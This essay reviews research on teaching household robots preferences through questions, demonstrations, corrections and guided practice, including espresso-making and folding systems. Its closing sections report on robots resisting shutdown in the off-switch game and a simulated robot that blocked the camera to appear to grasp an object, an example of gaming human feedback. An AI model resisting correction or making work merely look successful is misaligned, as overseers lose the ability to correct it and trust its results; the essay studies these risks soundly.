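| The examples and its own summary of them | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The scenarios had three or four places on average, so random guessing would score about 30%. Common sense adds only about 15 points. The examples taught the model far more about what each person wanted. Writing a summary first helped because, without one, the model tended to choose sensible places that weren't the ones the person used.

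A real robot put 85% of 240 objects in the right place. The language model chose correctly every time, and the errors came from failing to spot, recognise or handle objects. The summary also helped with recognition, since the robot only had to tell light clothes from dark ones rather than identify each garment.

Every scenario in this test followed a neat rule, but most homes don't. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, deal with households with less regular habits. Their system, APOLLO, trains a small model for each person and room on a few past arrangements. The model scores every surface where an object might go, as well as the option of not putting it away in that room at all. When the best options score almost the same, APOLLO passes the decision to a large language model.

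The option of leaving an object alone is important because, without it, a robot that picks up a screwdriver in the bathroom has to find a bathroom shelf for it. Collin and Ayub report that APOLLO did better than earlier systems based on language models while consulting a language model much less often. They call this initial evidence because a language model invented many of the test households, whose preferences nobody checked against real people. One invented resident can reach only low shelves, and another covers every surface with things she likes to look at.

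APOLLO also seems to use the wrong source for its answers. When it cannot determine where a family keeps something, it queries a model with general knowledge of homes, which was the weak option in the *TidyBot* test. The model is given the family's earlier arrangements, but an owner in the next room could say where the object goes. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes that people place objects according to practicality, habit, what belongs with what, and common sense. In that study, the computed arrangements matched people's preferences when the weights on these four considerations came from the participants.

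### Whose cup it is

Hu and colleagues built a system, EgoAsk, to ask the owner such questions. She wears smart glasses with a camera, and the robot shares her view as she does her chores. The system stores her answers in a record that links people, objects and facts. If she says "I only use this cup for water", it stores a link between her, that cup and water, and keeps the word "only". It also stores when she said this, and updates the entry if she explicitly corrects it. When she later asks for water, the robot can look up the cup and then use its cameras to find where it is now.

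The system chooses its questions by comparing what a future task would require with what the record already contains:

1. It picks an object that has stayed in view, preferring the one that takes up most of the picture.
2. It looks up chores in which the robot might handle that object, such as fetching a cup for a drink, washing it or putting it away.
3. For each chore, a language model lists personal facts that could change what the robot does. It has to imagine two possible answers and explain how each would lead to a different action.
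4. It removes facts already in the record and postpones questions that the person recently skipped.
5. It scores what is left and asks about the fact with the highest score.

The third step follows the same principle as the assistance game, in which information is worth having only if it changes what the robot does. The score in the last step is

V = R × U

where R is how closely the fact relates to what the person is doing now and U is how useful it would be later, each from 0 to 2. Suppose she is drinking from a cup. What she usually drinks from it might score 2 × 2 = 4, where the cup goes might score 1 × 2 = 2, and where she bought it would score 0 because the answer is no use to the robot.

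Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, a fact unrelated to her present activity also scores 0, however useful it is. This keeps the robot from asking odd questions, such as one about the fuse box while she eats breakfast. But it also means the robot may not ask about the spare coffee until it sees something related, such as a nearly empty bag. Like plain watching, EgoAsk is therefore weak at learning about rarely used places, and a tour would teach the robot about them better.

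EgoAsk combines watching with teaching. The woman makes coffee much as she usually would, and the robot works out from the video what she is doing. It chooses a question based on what it sees, and she answers. Asking "Is this your favourite mug, or just the nearest?" could settle in a few seconds whether she prefers the mug she is using.

### Questions during the chores

Hu and colleagues tested whether people find this easier than deciding for themselves what to teach. Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied a laboratory furnished as a home. Each did three rounds, with five objects per round, and taught the robot in a different way each time. In one round they decided what to tell it and when. In another, the robot asked its questions after they had finished tidying, and in another it asked them during the task. It could ask up to three questions per object. The order of the rounds varied between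 participants, who then rated each round from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more burden:

| | User leads | Questions after the task | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

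Overall workload did not differ significantly. The clearest benefit of the robot's questions was that people spent less effort working out what information it lacked. Some said they would never have thought to mention certain facts, such as what they used a laptop for, because these seemed too obvious.

Questions during the task also spared people from having to remember what they had done, but this result comes from a single questionnaire item. The researchers had planned to combine three items, but the answers weren't consistent with each other. The evidence on interruption is even weaker, because the direct comparison between questions during and after the task was only just significant and the overall test across the three conditions was not.

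However, some participants complained that the robot's questions interrupted them. One had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. Another found the many detailed questions disruptive, and a third preferred to answer afterwards, somewhere comfortable. Others accepted the pauses because answering while holding the object was easier than remembering it later.

EgoAsk's score does not account for how inconvenient an interruption is. Suppose the robot has a 30% chance of picking the wrong mug, and a wrong mug would rate 5 on an invented scale of inconvenience to the woman. Guessing then has an expected inconvenience of 1.5. If a question rates 1 while she is sitting with her coffee and 3 while she is carrying a hot pan, the robot should ask in the first situation and wait in the second. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend that, just before asking, the robot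 check again whether the moment is convenient.

The study leaves out much that would matter in a home. Participants had to imagine that the laboratory's objects were their own household belongings, so they presumably invented some of the "personal" facts. A person leading the lesson could say as little as they liked, while someone in the other rounds might face 15 questions. Equal workload would be a good result if the robot learned much more from the questions, but nobody measured how accurate or complete its record was.

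### Naming the doubt before asking for a demonstration

EgoAsk's questions need only a spoken answer. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* distinguishes three types of question. In a kitchen, a robot might make a label query by asking whether a cup is full enough, a demonstration query by asking someone to show it how to pour, or a feature query by asking whether the distance between the cup and a laptop matters.

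Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot name a feature it is unsure about and then request demonstrations. Their example is a person who guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright each time, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not mind how close it gets, or she may mind a good deal but have been concentrating on the cup. Their model of a demonstration τ separates these two possibilities:

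P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. The formula multiplies θᵢ by βᵢ, so her demonstrations look the same whether she doesn't care or isn't paying attention. This is a small version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about telling wishes from mistakes. But here the robot can ask her to think about the laptop. Her attention to it should then be high in the next demonstrations, so they should show how much she cares.

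A language model first rules out features that hardly anyone would care about, such as the distance from an apple. The robot then looks for the doubtful feature by measuring how much each remaining one varies across demonstrations. Suppose the cup passes 10, 25 and 40 centimetres from the laptop in three demonstrations, while its tilt stays between 2 and 3 degrees. Centimetres and degrees aren't comparable, so the robot compares each feature's spread with two sets of simulated demonstrations, one in which the demonstrator took care over that feature and one in which she ignored it.

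The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it relies more on the new demonstrations for the laptop and more on the old ones for everything else. In simulation, this method recovered the true rewards better than asking about features at random.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The researchers told them to keep it upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot already had a set of demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. It asked for three more per task under each of three conditions: with no guidance, after showing how it would currently do the task, or after naming the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues predicted that naming the feature would give better rewards, lower workload and a better-liked method:

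| | No guidance | Robot shows its current behaviour | Robot names the feature | Prediction supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 | Yes |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 | No |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 | No |

The improvement in reward is small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements in the test set. It also depends on the weighting of the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted old and new demonstrations equally, those that people gave after hearing the feature named made the robot slightly worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

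The question still helps. A robot that gives no guidance can't safely use the weighting, because it doesn't know what the person was paying attention to. If the robot names the feature, it can assume she was thinking about the laptop. Participants reported concentrating on the feature it named, whereas those who had only watched its attempt often misidentified the problem. Some still liked watching the attempt best, because it gave them a specific path to correct.

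The robot in this experiment always named the right feature, and everyone knew that all four aims mattered, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a person doesn't mind how close the cup gets. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters. A spoken "no" would take a second or two, while three demonstrations took about 50 seconds.

### Whether asking saves effort

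An older experiment suggests why questions can improve learning without shortening the lesson. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use paper shapes to teach a robot called Simon what counted as a "house" and three other figures. Simon kept a list of the rules that best fitted the examples so far, and asked for a new example that would split those rules as evenly as possible between yes and no. If eight rules remain, the answer to such a question leaves four, and two more questions can narrow them to one.

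When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught the rule exactly. Questions made the learning more accurate and reduced the number of examples Simon needed, but teaching did not take significantly less time. People overestimated what the silent robot had learned and stopped too early. When it asked questions, they underestimated its progress and kept teaching after it had finished learning. Everyone taught the silent robot first, and each way of teaching used a different figure, so practice or an easier figure may explain part of the improvement.

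None of the three experiments found that questions significantly reduced overall effort. With 12 to 24 participants each, they could easily have missed a modest reduction. Merker and colleagues also fixed the number of demonstrations, so their robot couldn't save people effort by needing fewer of them. On present evidence, asking questions helps a robot get more out of a lesson but hasn't been shown to make the lesson easier overall. Questions may save effort later, if a better-taught robot makes fewer mistakes that someone has to correct.

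A robot could shorten the lesson by saying what it has learned and when it has learned enough. EgoAsk acknowledged answers with "Okay, I've remembered it", which left one participant wondering what it had remembered. If the robot instead said, "Your blue mug goes on the second hook," the user could correct a mistake immediately or stop explaining. People also want some control over when the robot asks questions. Cakmak and colleagues asked participants to choose between a robot that decided when to ask and one that waited for an invitation, and two thirds chose the one that waited. In a kitchen, the robot could save its questions until the user has sat down.

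## The case for practice under a person's guidance

The case for practice is that a robot's own attempts take it into the situations it most needs to learn about, and a person who is there can help it out of them. A robot that has had the tour, the warnings and the answers to its questions may still knock the filter basket against the coffee machine when it first picks it up, leaving the basket crooked and the grounds spilled. The woman never showed it this situation because she doesn't knock the basket, and she couldn't have told it what to do unless she had guessed how it would go wrong.

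Physical Intelligence says it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time by training it on demonstrations, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. If the gripper closes in slightly the wrong place, the scene looks a little different from anything in the training data, and the robot is then more likely to make another, bigger mistake.

### How small mistakes grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. A robot that has learned only by copying an expert differs from her with probability ε in the situations she meets. Its total cost is then at most

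expert's cost + T²ε

The number of steps is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and it can spoil all the steps that follow. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100. A robot can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so the formula sets no useful limit in this case.

This is a worst case, but the result is still discouraging under milder assumptions. If the robot has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one, it completes all 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and on average about 37 of its steps go wrong. If it could recover immediately, an average of one step would go wrong.

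The paper's remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in situations that the learner reaches by itself:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the robot learns to copy her.
2. The robot attempts the task, and she gives the action she would have taken in each situation it reached.
3. The robot adds her answers to the earlier data and trains on all of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

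After enough rounds, the total cost is at most

expert's cost + uTε

plus a constant that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot gets itself into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the final cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u is 1, the same error rate and number of steps give an extra cost of about 1, compared with 100 for copying.

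That comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because an error rate of 1% is harder to reach when the situations include those created by the robot's own mistakes. The size of u also depends on the mistake. If the robot spills some grounds, the woman can wipe them up and carry on, so u is small. But if it smashes the only pot, she can't make the coffee either, so u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying. So besides corrections, the robot needs warnings about mistakes that no one can fix.

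Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A program trained to copy a person's steering kept falling off, no matter how many of the person's laps it trained on, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles because it had never seen what to do right next to one. It learned to get free only when its training included the places where it had got stuck.

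The original DAgger is awkward for someone teaching a robot with two arms, because she has to say what she would have done at every moment of an attempt she isn't controlling. Many robotics groups now use a version in which she watches and takes over the controls when something goes wrong.

### Scores, advice and takeovers

Taking over requires someone who can steer the robot's arms. Saying "good" or "bad" is much easier, and Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built a learner that needs nothing more. It learns to predict the score H that the person would give to each action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest prediction:

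a = argmax H(s, a)

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a program that learned to play the video game Tetris from scores given by human trainers. The trainers had about 10 minutes of practice and then a session of about 15 minutes. By its third game, the program was clearing more than 50 lines per game, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that taught themselves. This method is appealing for robots because their attempts are expensive, and a person's scores reduce the number needed.

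However, the score a person gives the same action can change as the learner improves. Suppose the robot is learning to fill the coffee machine's water tank. In the first week it usually adds only a splash, so when it fills the tank halfway, the woman gives it +1. By the third week it usually fills the tank, so she gives it −1 for stopping halfway. A learner that assumes each action has a fixed score would average these two scores to zero.

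*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced a method called COACH that expects this change. It treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of what the learner would usually do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

To use invented values, a half-full tank is worth 5, the splash 2 and a nearly full tank 9. Stopping halfway then has an advantage of +3 in the first week and −4 in the third, so both of her scores were correct. COACH changes the policy after each score f by

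Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and α sets the size of the change. The change makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism.

Some evidence supports the assumption. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the researchers showed people good, average and bad performances and found that the scores for an action depended on which performance they had been watching. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve, and that a trainer used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version that learned from raw images in Minecraft. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls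 the test problems for that version simplistic, and following someone around on wheels is a much simpler task for a robot than grinding coffee.

People who can only give a robot scores also try to use them for guidance, which scores can't express. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had people teach a simulated robot by reward and punishment. The teachers changed their approach as they worked out how the robot learned, and they used rewards to guide its next action as well as to judge its last one. Someone might praise a robot for standing near the flour, hoping it will pick the flour up. An ordinary learning algorithm would attribute the praise to the robot's last action, which may have been closing the fridge.

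Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, therefore changed the simulated robot so that people could guide its next action separately from scoring the last one. A second study found significant improvements on several measures. Their earlier article, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), also proposed making the robot's learning more visible to the teacher and having the robot respond to its errors.

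Advice about the next action helps because it leaves the robot fewer actions to try. Suppose a recipe has five steps, with six possible actions at each and only one of them right. A robot that tries actions at random has a 1 in 7,776 chance of getting the whole recipe right. If a person's advice narrows each choice to two actions, including the right one, the chance rises to 1 in 32.

A person can also advise the robot to do more or less of something. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes a second method named COACH, which takes a signal of +1 or −1 and moves the action in that direction. If the robot tilts a jug by 40 degrees and the person says "more", it might tilt the jug by 45 degrees next time. The person doesn't need to know the right angle, only whether the robot should tilt the jug more or less.

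A takeover gives the most information because it shows the robot a whole sequence of movements that leads out of trouble, which the robot can copy as it would a demonstration. All of these methods can also be combined with practice that no person scores. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes a program that learned first from a person and then from the task's own rewards. The robots that now make espresso learn in roughly the same order.

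### From robot arms to espresso

HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), was an influential system for physical robots. It stores demonstrations and takeovers along with the robot's own attempts, and learns from these recordings repeatedly. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems of this kind learned tasks involving delicate contact within hours of robot time. But they trained a small network for each task more or less from scratch, so it lacked the broad abilities of a vision-language-action model. HIL-SERL is still a standard point of comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tested it against newer methods on five tasks, each starting with 20 demonstrations and continuing with practice while a person made corrections.

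Physical Intelligence applied the approach to a large model with RECAP, the method behind its espresso robot. The company started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, and added more for the task being taught. During practice, a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert was ready to take over.

A second model learned from these marks to predict how many steps remained until the task was complete, with a large penalty for attempts that would fail. RECAP uses the predictions to work out each action's advantage:

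A = steps left now − steps left 50 steps later − 50

Suppose the model predicts 600 steps left as the robot reaches for the portafilter, the handled holder for ground coffee. If it predicts 520 left after the next 50 steps, the advantage is +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the robot instead grips the portafilter at a bad angle during those 50 steps, the prediction might rise to 700, for an advantage of −150. The robot then learns that the grip was the mistake, even though the failure comes later, when the portafilter won't fit into the machine.

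RECAP labels each action as good or bad according to its advantage, with the threshold usually set so that about 40% of the practice data counts as good. It trains the robot on all of the actions, including the bad ones, with their labels. When the robot is later put to use, its instructions include the "good" label. When an expert takes over, the expert's actions always count as good, which assumes that experts don't make bad corrections.

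Physical Intelligence compared robots before and after practice. Both had already learned the task from demonstrations:

| Task | Practice attempts | Successes per hour | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 414 alone, 429 with takeovers | More than doubled | Above 90% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 alone | Rose by half | Above 90% |
| Folding mixed laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 alone, 287 with takeovers | More than doubled | Below 90% |
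| Assembling boxes in a factory | 1,200 alone, 720 with takeovers | Doubled | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

These are large improvements on difficult tasks. The espresso had to be ready within 200 seconds, from grinding the beans to serving the cup, without a serious spill. However, the box robot completed fewer boxes per hour after its first round of practice and improved only after the second. The learning method also mattered. On the T-shirt task, robots trained on the same practice data with two established methods did barely better than the robot that had learned from demonstrations.

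Physical Intelligence's two accounts of its espresso results don't quite agree. The paper says that practice roughly halved the failures, so if the success rate ended above 90%, it must have started at around 80% or higher. The company's blog post says the success rate more than doubled, which would require a start of 50% or less. The paper's claim is more cautious and probably more reliable.

The T-shirt result shows that a robot can improve without takeovers, although this one already succeeded nearly every time when practice began and mostly got faster. By then it folded almost as fast as the expert, who had trouble finding anything to correct. According to the paper, takeovers in general disrupt the task, vary in quality and can't improve subtle things such as overall speed; they fix large mistakes, and practice alone refines the rest. The paper doesn't report an espresso robot trained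 without takeovers, so its results don't show how much the 429 corrected attempts contributed.

### What came after

After each batch of attempts, RECAP retrains a model that has billions of adjustable numbers. Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, wanted a robot that could improve while it practised. They leave the large model unchanged and have it produce a compact summary of its input. A small network uses this summary to adjust the large model's proposed movements, and training keeps the adjusted movements close to the originals. The small network can update hundreds of times a second.

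In the method Xu and colleagues tested, the robot practises only the part of a task where it tends to fail. This partly answers a complaint in *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) that earlier systems had to learn the whole task by practice, even the easy parts. The test tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a network cable and a charger. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure and could take over from the robot. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot became up to three times as fast in the hardest part of the tasks.

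Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives more detail on the network cable. The robot's median time to insert it fell from 228 time steps to 66, while people steering the robot had needed 146. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than the fastest demonstration in its training data. Copying alone would be unlikely to produce that speed, so the result is good evidence that practice adds something demonstrations lack.

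A robot may also benefit from practice that other robots have done. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general model that Physical Intelligence trained partly on recordings of other robots practising, including their failures. The training data included labels for the speed and quality of each attempt and for where the mistakes were. The company says the model makes espresso as well as specialist models that learned by practice, without separate training for that task. If so, a family that buys such a robot won't have to sit through hundreds of failed attempts at making espresso.

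The same model can learn from spoken coaching. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The researchers can then train the system's planner on such instructions, so that the robot gives itself the steps next time. Spoken coaching resembles the guided attempt in the original coffee example, and it is much easier for an owner than steering a pair of robot arms.

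### Breakages and supervision

The most obvious objection to practice is that the robot will break things. Xu and colleagues note that every failure takes effort and wears out the robot. If a robot broke a cup in 2% of its attempts, it would break about 17 cups over the 843 attempts in the espresso practice. A laboratory can buy more cups, but a failure in a home could also start a fire, injure a toddler or break an heirloom.

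Current methods limit the danger by starting with a robot that is already fairly competent and keeping it from trying anything very different from what it already does. Physical Intelligence describes its own robot's exploration as largely greedy: the robot does what seems best and discovers alternatives only through random variation or when a person takes over. This makes practice safer, but also less likely to uncover a much better way of doing the task. A robot that holds the jug awkwardly may get faster but keep the same grip until someone shows it another.

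A person ready to take over can prevent some accidents if she sees them coming. If a mistake can't be undone, she has to step in before the robot makes it, and nobody can watch that closely for long. Guided practice therefore suits tasks like pouring and folding better than tasks that involve a flame.

The second drawback is supervision, because RECAP still relies on people to mark attempts, take over and reset the scene. If each espresso attempt took 200 seconds, 843 of them would take about 47 hours, not counting time to clean up and start again. That extra time can be longer than the practice itself. The robot took two hours to learn to plug in the network cable but spent only 15 minutes of that moving, and resets and other overhead took up the rest.

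A household couldn't easily provide this much practice. At two coffees a day, 843 attempts would take about 14 months. It makes more sense for the manufacturer to provide most of the practice and for the family to help only with what differs in its own kitchen, such as a stiff lid or an unusual machine. The network-cable result suggests that a couple of hours could be enough for one difficult movement, though experts achieved it in a laboratory.

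### How far a program can replace the person

Practicing in a simulated kitchen avoids real breakage and cleaning, but the simulator has to model wet coffee grounds, stiff lids and crumpled cloth accurately. Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* reports that researchers at Physical Intelligence think simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the complexity of the physical world. Neither company is a neutral judge, since Physical Intelligence has built its business on real-world data and Sequoia has invested in it. Simulated practice can also take a great many attempts. Xu and colleagues mention one method for improving an existing model that took millions of steps and that its developers had demonstrated only in simulation.

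Learned estimates of value have replaced more of the person's scoring. A TAMER trainer has to keep scoring the program as it plays. RECAP's robot sends about 50 commands a second, or 10,000 in a 200-second attempt, but the person gives only one mark, at the end. A second model supplies the other scores by comparing its predictions from one moment to the next. Some systems automate the final mark too. ConRFT, which Xu and colleagues describe, trains a program to recognise whether an attempt has succeeded.

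Automated help with corrections is less advanced. ARCHITECT, the system that learns from spoken corrections, performed far worse when a vision-language model wrote the corrections than when an expert did. Physical Intelligence hopes a planning model could eventually work out how to reset the scene, which would remove another of the person's jobs.

A value estimate still depends on people to define success. In one experiment, the company wanted T-shirts folded with the collar centred and facing up, and started each attempt in a position from which the robot often got this wrong. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper attributes this to practice without any takeovers, but its appendix also lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. In either case, the robot learned to put the collar face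 up because the people marking its attempts counted anything else as a failure. A family that wanted collars face down would have to mark the attempts by that standard instead.

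## Does guided practice align the robot with what the person wants?

Practice makes a robot better at whatever its score measures, even when that makes the results worse for its owner. Suppose a robot practises clearing the breakfast table, and a program scores each attempt by how much of the table is empty at the end. The table holds ten dishes and a half-finished jigsaw that belongs to the owner's son. The owner values each cleared dish at 1 and a broken-up jigsaw at −20. At first the robot has a 0.6 probability of clearing each item, so on average a morning's work is worth 6 − 12 = −6 to her. After a month of practice the probability is 0.98, and the average falls to 9.8 − 19.6 = −9.8.

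She would step in when she first saw it reach for the jigsaw. If the robot stores what she does as an example to copy, as the espresso robot did with takeovers, it may learn to leave the jigsaw alone but still take apart the Lego castle her son starts later. If it instead infers that she doesn't want it to take apart things he hasn't finished, one correction could protect both the jigsaw and the castle. The claim that guided practice aligns a robot depends on the robot making this kind of inference.

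### What a push on the arm can teach

Robots have usually treated a person's push on the arm as a disturbance. The arm gives way while the person pushes, then returns to its planned path when she lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

They assume, as in apprenticeship learning, that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot first estimates the path the person seems to want, by bending the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then changes its weights:

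new θ = old θ + α [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

As before, θ is the list of weights and Φ gives the feature totals for a path. α sets how far the robot moves its weights after one push. If the corrected path has less of some feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature falls. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that people's corrections are nearly optimal for what they want.

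Suppose a robot carries a mug over a table at a height of 0.5, where 1 is as high as it can reach. Its weight on height is +0.2, because high paths clear whatever is on the table. Its owner thinks the mug would smash if it slipped from that height, so she pushes the arm down to 0.2. With α at 2, the new weight is 0.2 + 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.4. Before the push, the high path scored 0.10 and the low one 0.04. Now they score −0.20 and −0.08, so the robot keeps the mug low after she lets go.

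People rarely change just one thing when they push a heavy arm. If her push also tips the mug, so that its tilt goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the same rule raises the weight on tilt by 0.2. A robot that started with a weight of −0.3 on tilt would now have −0.1, and would give much less priority to keeping the coffee level. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call this unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. To prevent it, they update only the feature the person was most likely trying to correct, which here is height. Someone who wanted to correct two features would presumably have to push twice.

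Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original rule on a real robot arm with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The arm tilted a cup, carried it too high, or passed it over a laptop, and participants pushed it to correct the movement. When the arm learned from the pushes, people used less force, spent less time pushing, and got movements closer to the intended ones than when it gave way without learning. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated how well the learning arm understood them at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other, but they didn't find it easier to predict.

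This is good evidence from a physical robot that practice can correct an objective as well as a skill. But the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired path beforehand. The robot also considered only two features in each task, its speed and the feature that was wrong. A robot clearing a table might need to leave "things my son hasn't finished", and it has no ready-made feature for that.

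The lesson can carry over to new situations. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot corrected to stay closer to one table will also stay closer to a second. How far the lesson carries depends on how the robot interprets the correction, and one correction may not be enough to settle that. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action would be best under either of two goals, the robot can't become certain which goal she has, however reliably she acts. When the mother saves the jigsaw, she may be protecting unfinished things or anything of her son's, just as the woman with the blue mug might have been taking her favourite or the nearest. The mother would have to say which it is, or the robot would have to see her let it clear away a toy he had finished with.

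### What the timing of a correction shows

A robot can also learn from the timing of a person's interventions. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a real robot arm as it picked things up and put them down. Participants could pause the arm and redirect it.

Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into comparisons. The first kind assumes that the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matched points. It doesn't assume that the corrected path is the best possible, which is sensible because a person who grabs a robot's arm in mid-air is mostly trying to get it out of trouble. The second kind uses the robot's behaviour before the intervention, and assumes the person thought it either got steadily worse until she acted or improved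 at first and then got worse.

They trained small neural networks on these comparisons to estimate how much people valued what the robot was doing. Nobody can measure those values directly, so they tested the estimates in two ways. One was to work out where the person wanted the object to go. The other was to predict how long it would be before she stepped in:

| What the network learned from | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
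|---|---|---|
| Corrected path, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Corrected path as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Improvement, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

The first error is the distance between the network's probabilities for each possible goal and probabilities centred on the true goal, so lower is better. These figures come from the runs used to choose between versions of the method. In the final comparison, a system that combined the first and third rows did well on both tests. Shuffling the order of its estimates made its predictions of the intervention worse, so some of the information was in how the estimates changed over time.

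The study supports the idea that corrections are evidence about objectives, but the objective it tested was narrow: a spot on a table. The researchers also gave the network the correct spot during training, and a family's robot wouldn't have that information. The method worked about as well on people whose corrections weren't in the training data. This is useful for a manufacturer, but it suggests that the network learned what people have in common rather than what is particular to one family. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so the study doesn't show that the corrections would improve a robot's behavior.

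### Why a robot would accept being stopped

All of this assumes that the robot lets people correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot would have any reason to let a person switch it off. They argue that a robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let her decide. A robot that is certain of its objective seems to have a reason not to, because it can't finish the job once it is off.

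Suppose a robot is about to throw out the newspapers by the front door. This is worth 4 to its owner if she has finished with them and −6 if she is keeping them, and the robot is 70% sure she has finished. It has three options:

- Throwing them out without giving her a chance to object is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Announcing its plan and waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because she stops it whenever the papers are ones she wants.

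Waiting beats acting by 1.8, which is the loss her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

The robot must treat being stopped as information about what she wants. If it assumed the off switch was pressed at random half the time, like a power cut, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and it would do better to act at once. Treating human intervention as information also lets a robot learn from a push, so the case for learning from corrections and the case for accepting them depend on each other.

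The result is a theorem about one decision, and it doesn't describe robots like the one that makes espresso, whose score doesn't account for uncertainty about what its owner wants. The paper's simulations show that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants is safer to correct but less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of things it could do.

### Learning what looks good

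A robot trained to earn marks learns whatever earns them, and people can mark only what they see, so the robot may learn to look successful without doing the task. Pushes mostly avoid this risk. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's judgments of short video clips. Instead, it put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

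Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed the general problem of training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites their analysis as showing that such training can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. This can happen because a person's feedback reflects what she believes happened, so training raises the reward she believes she got.

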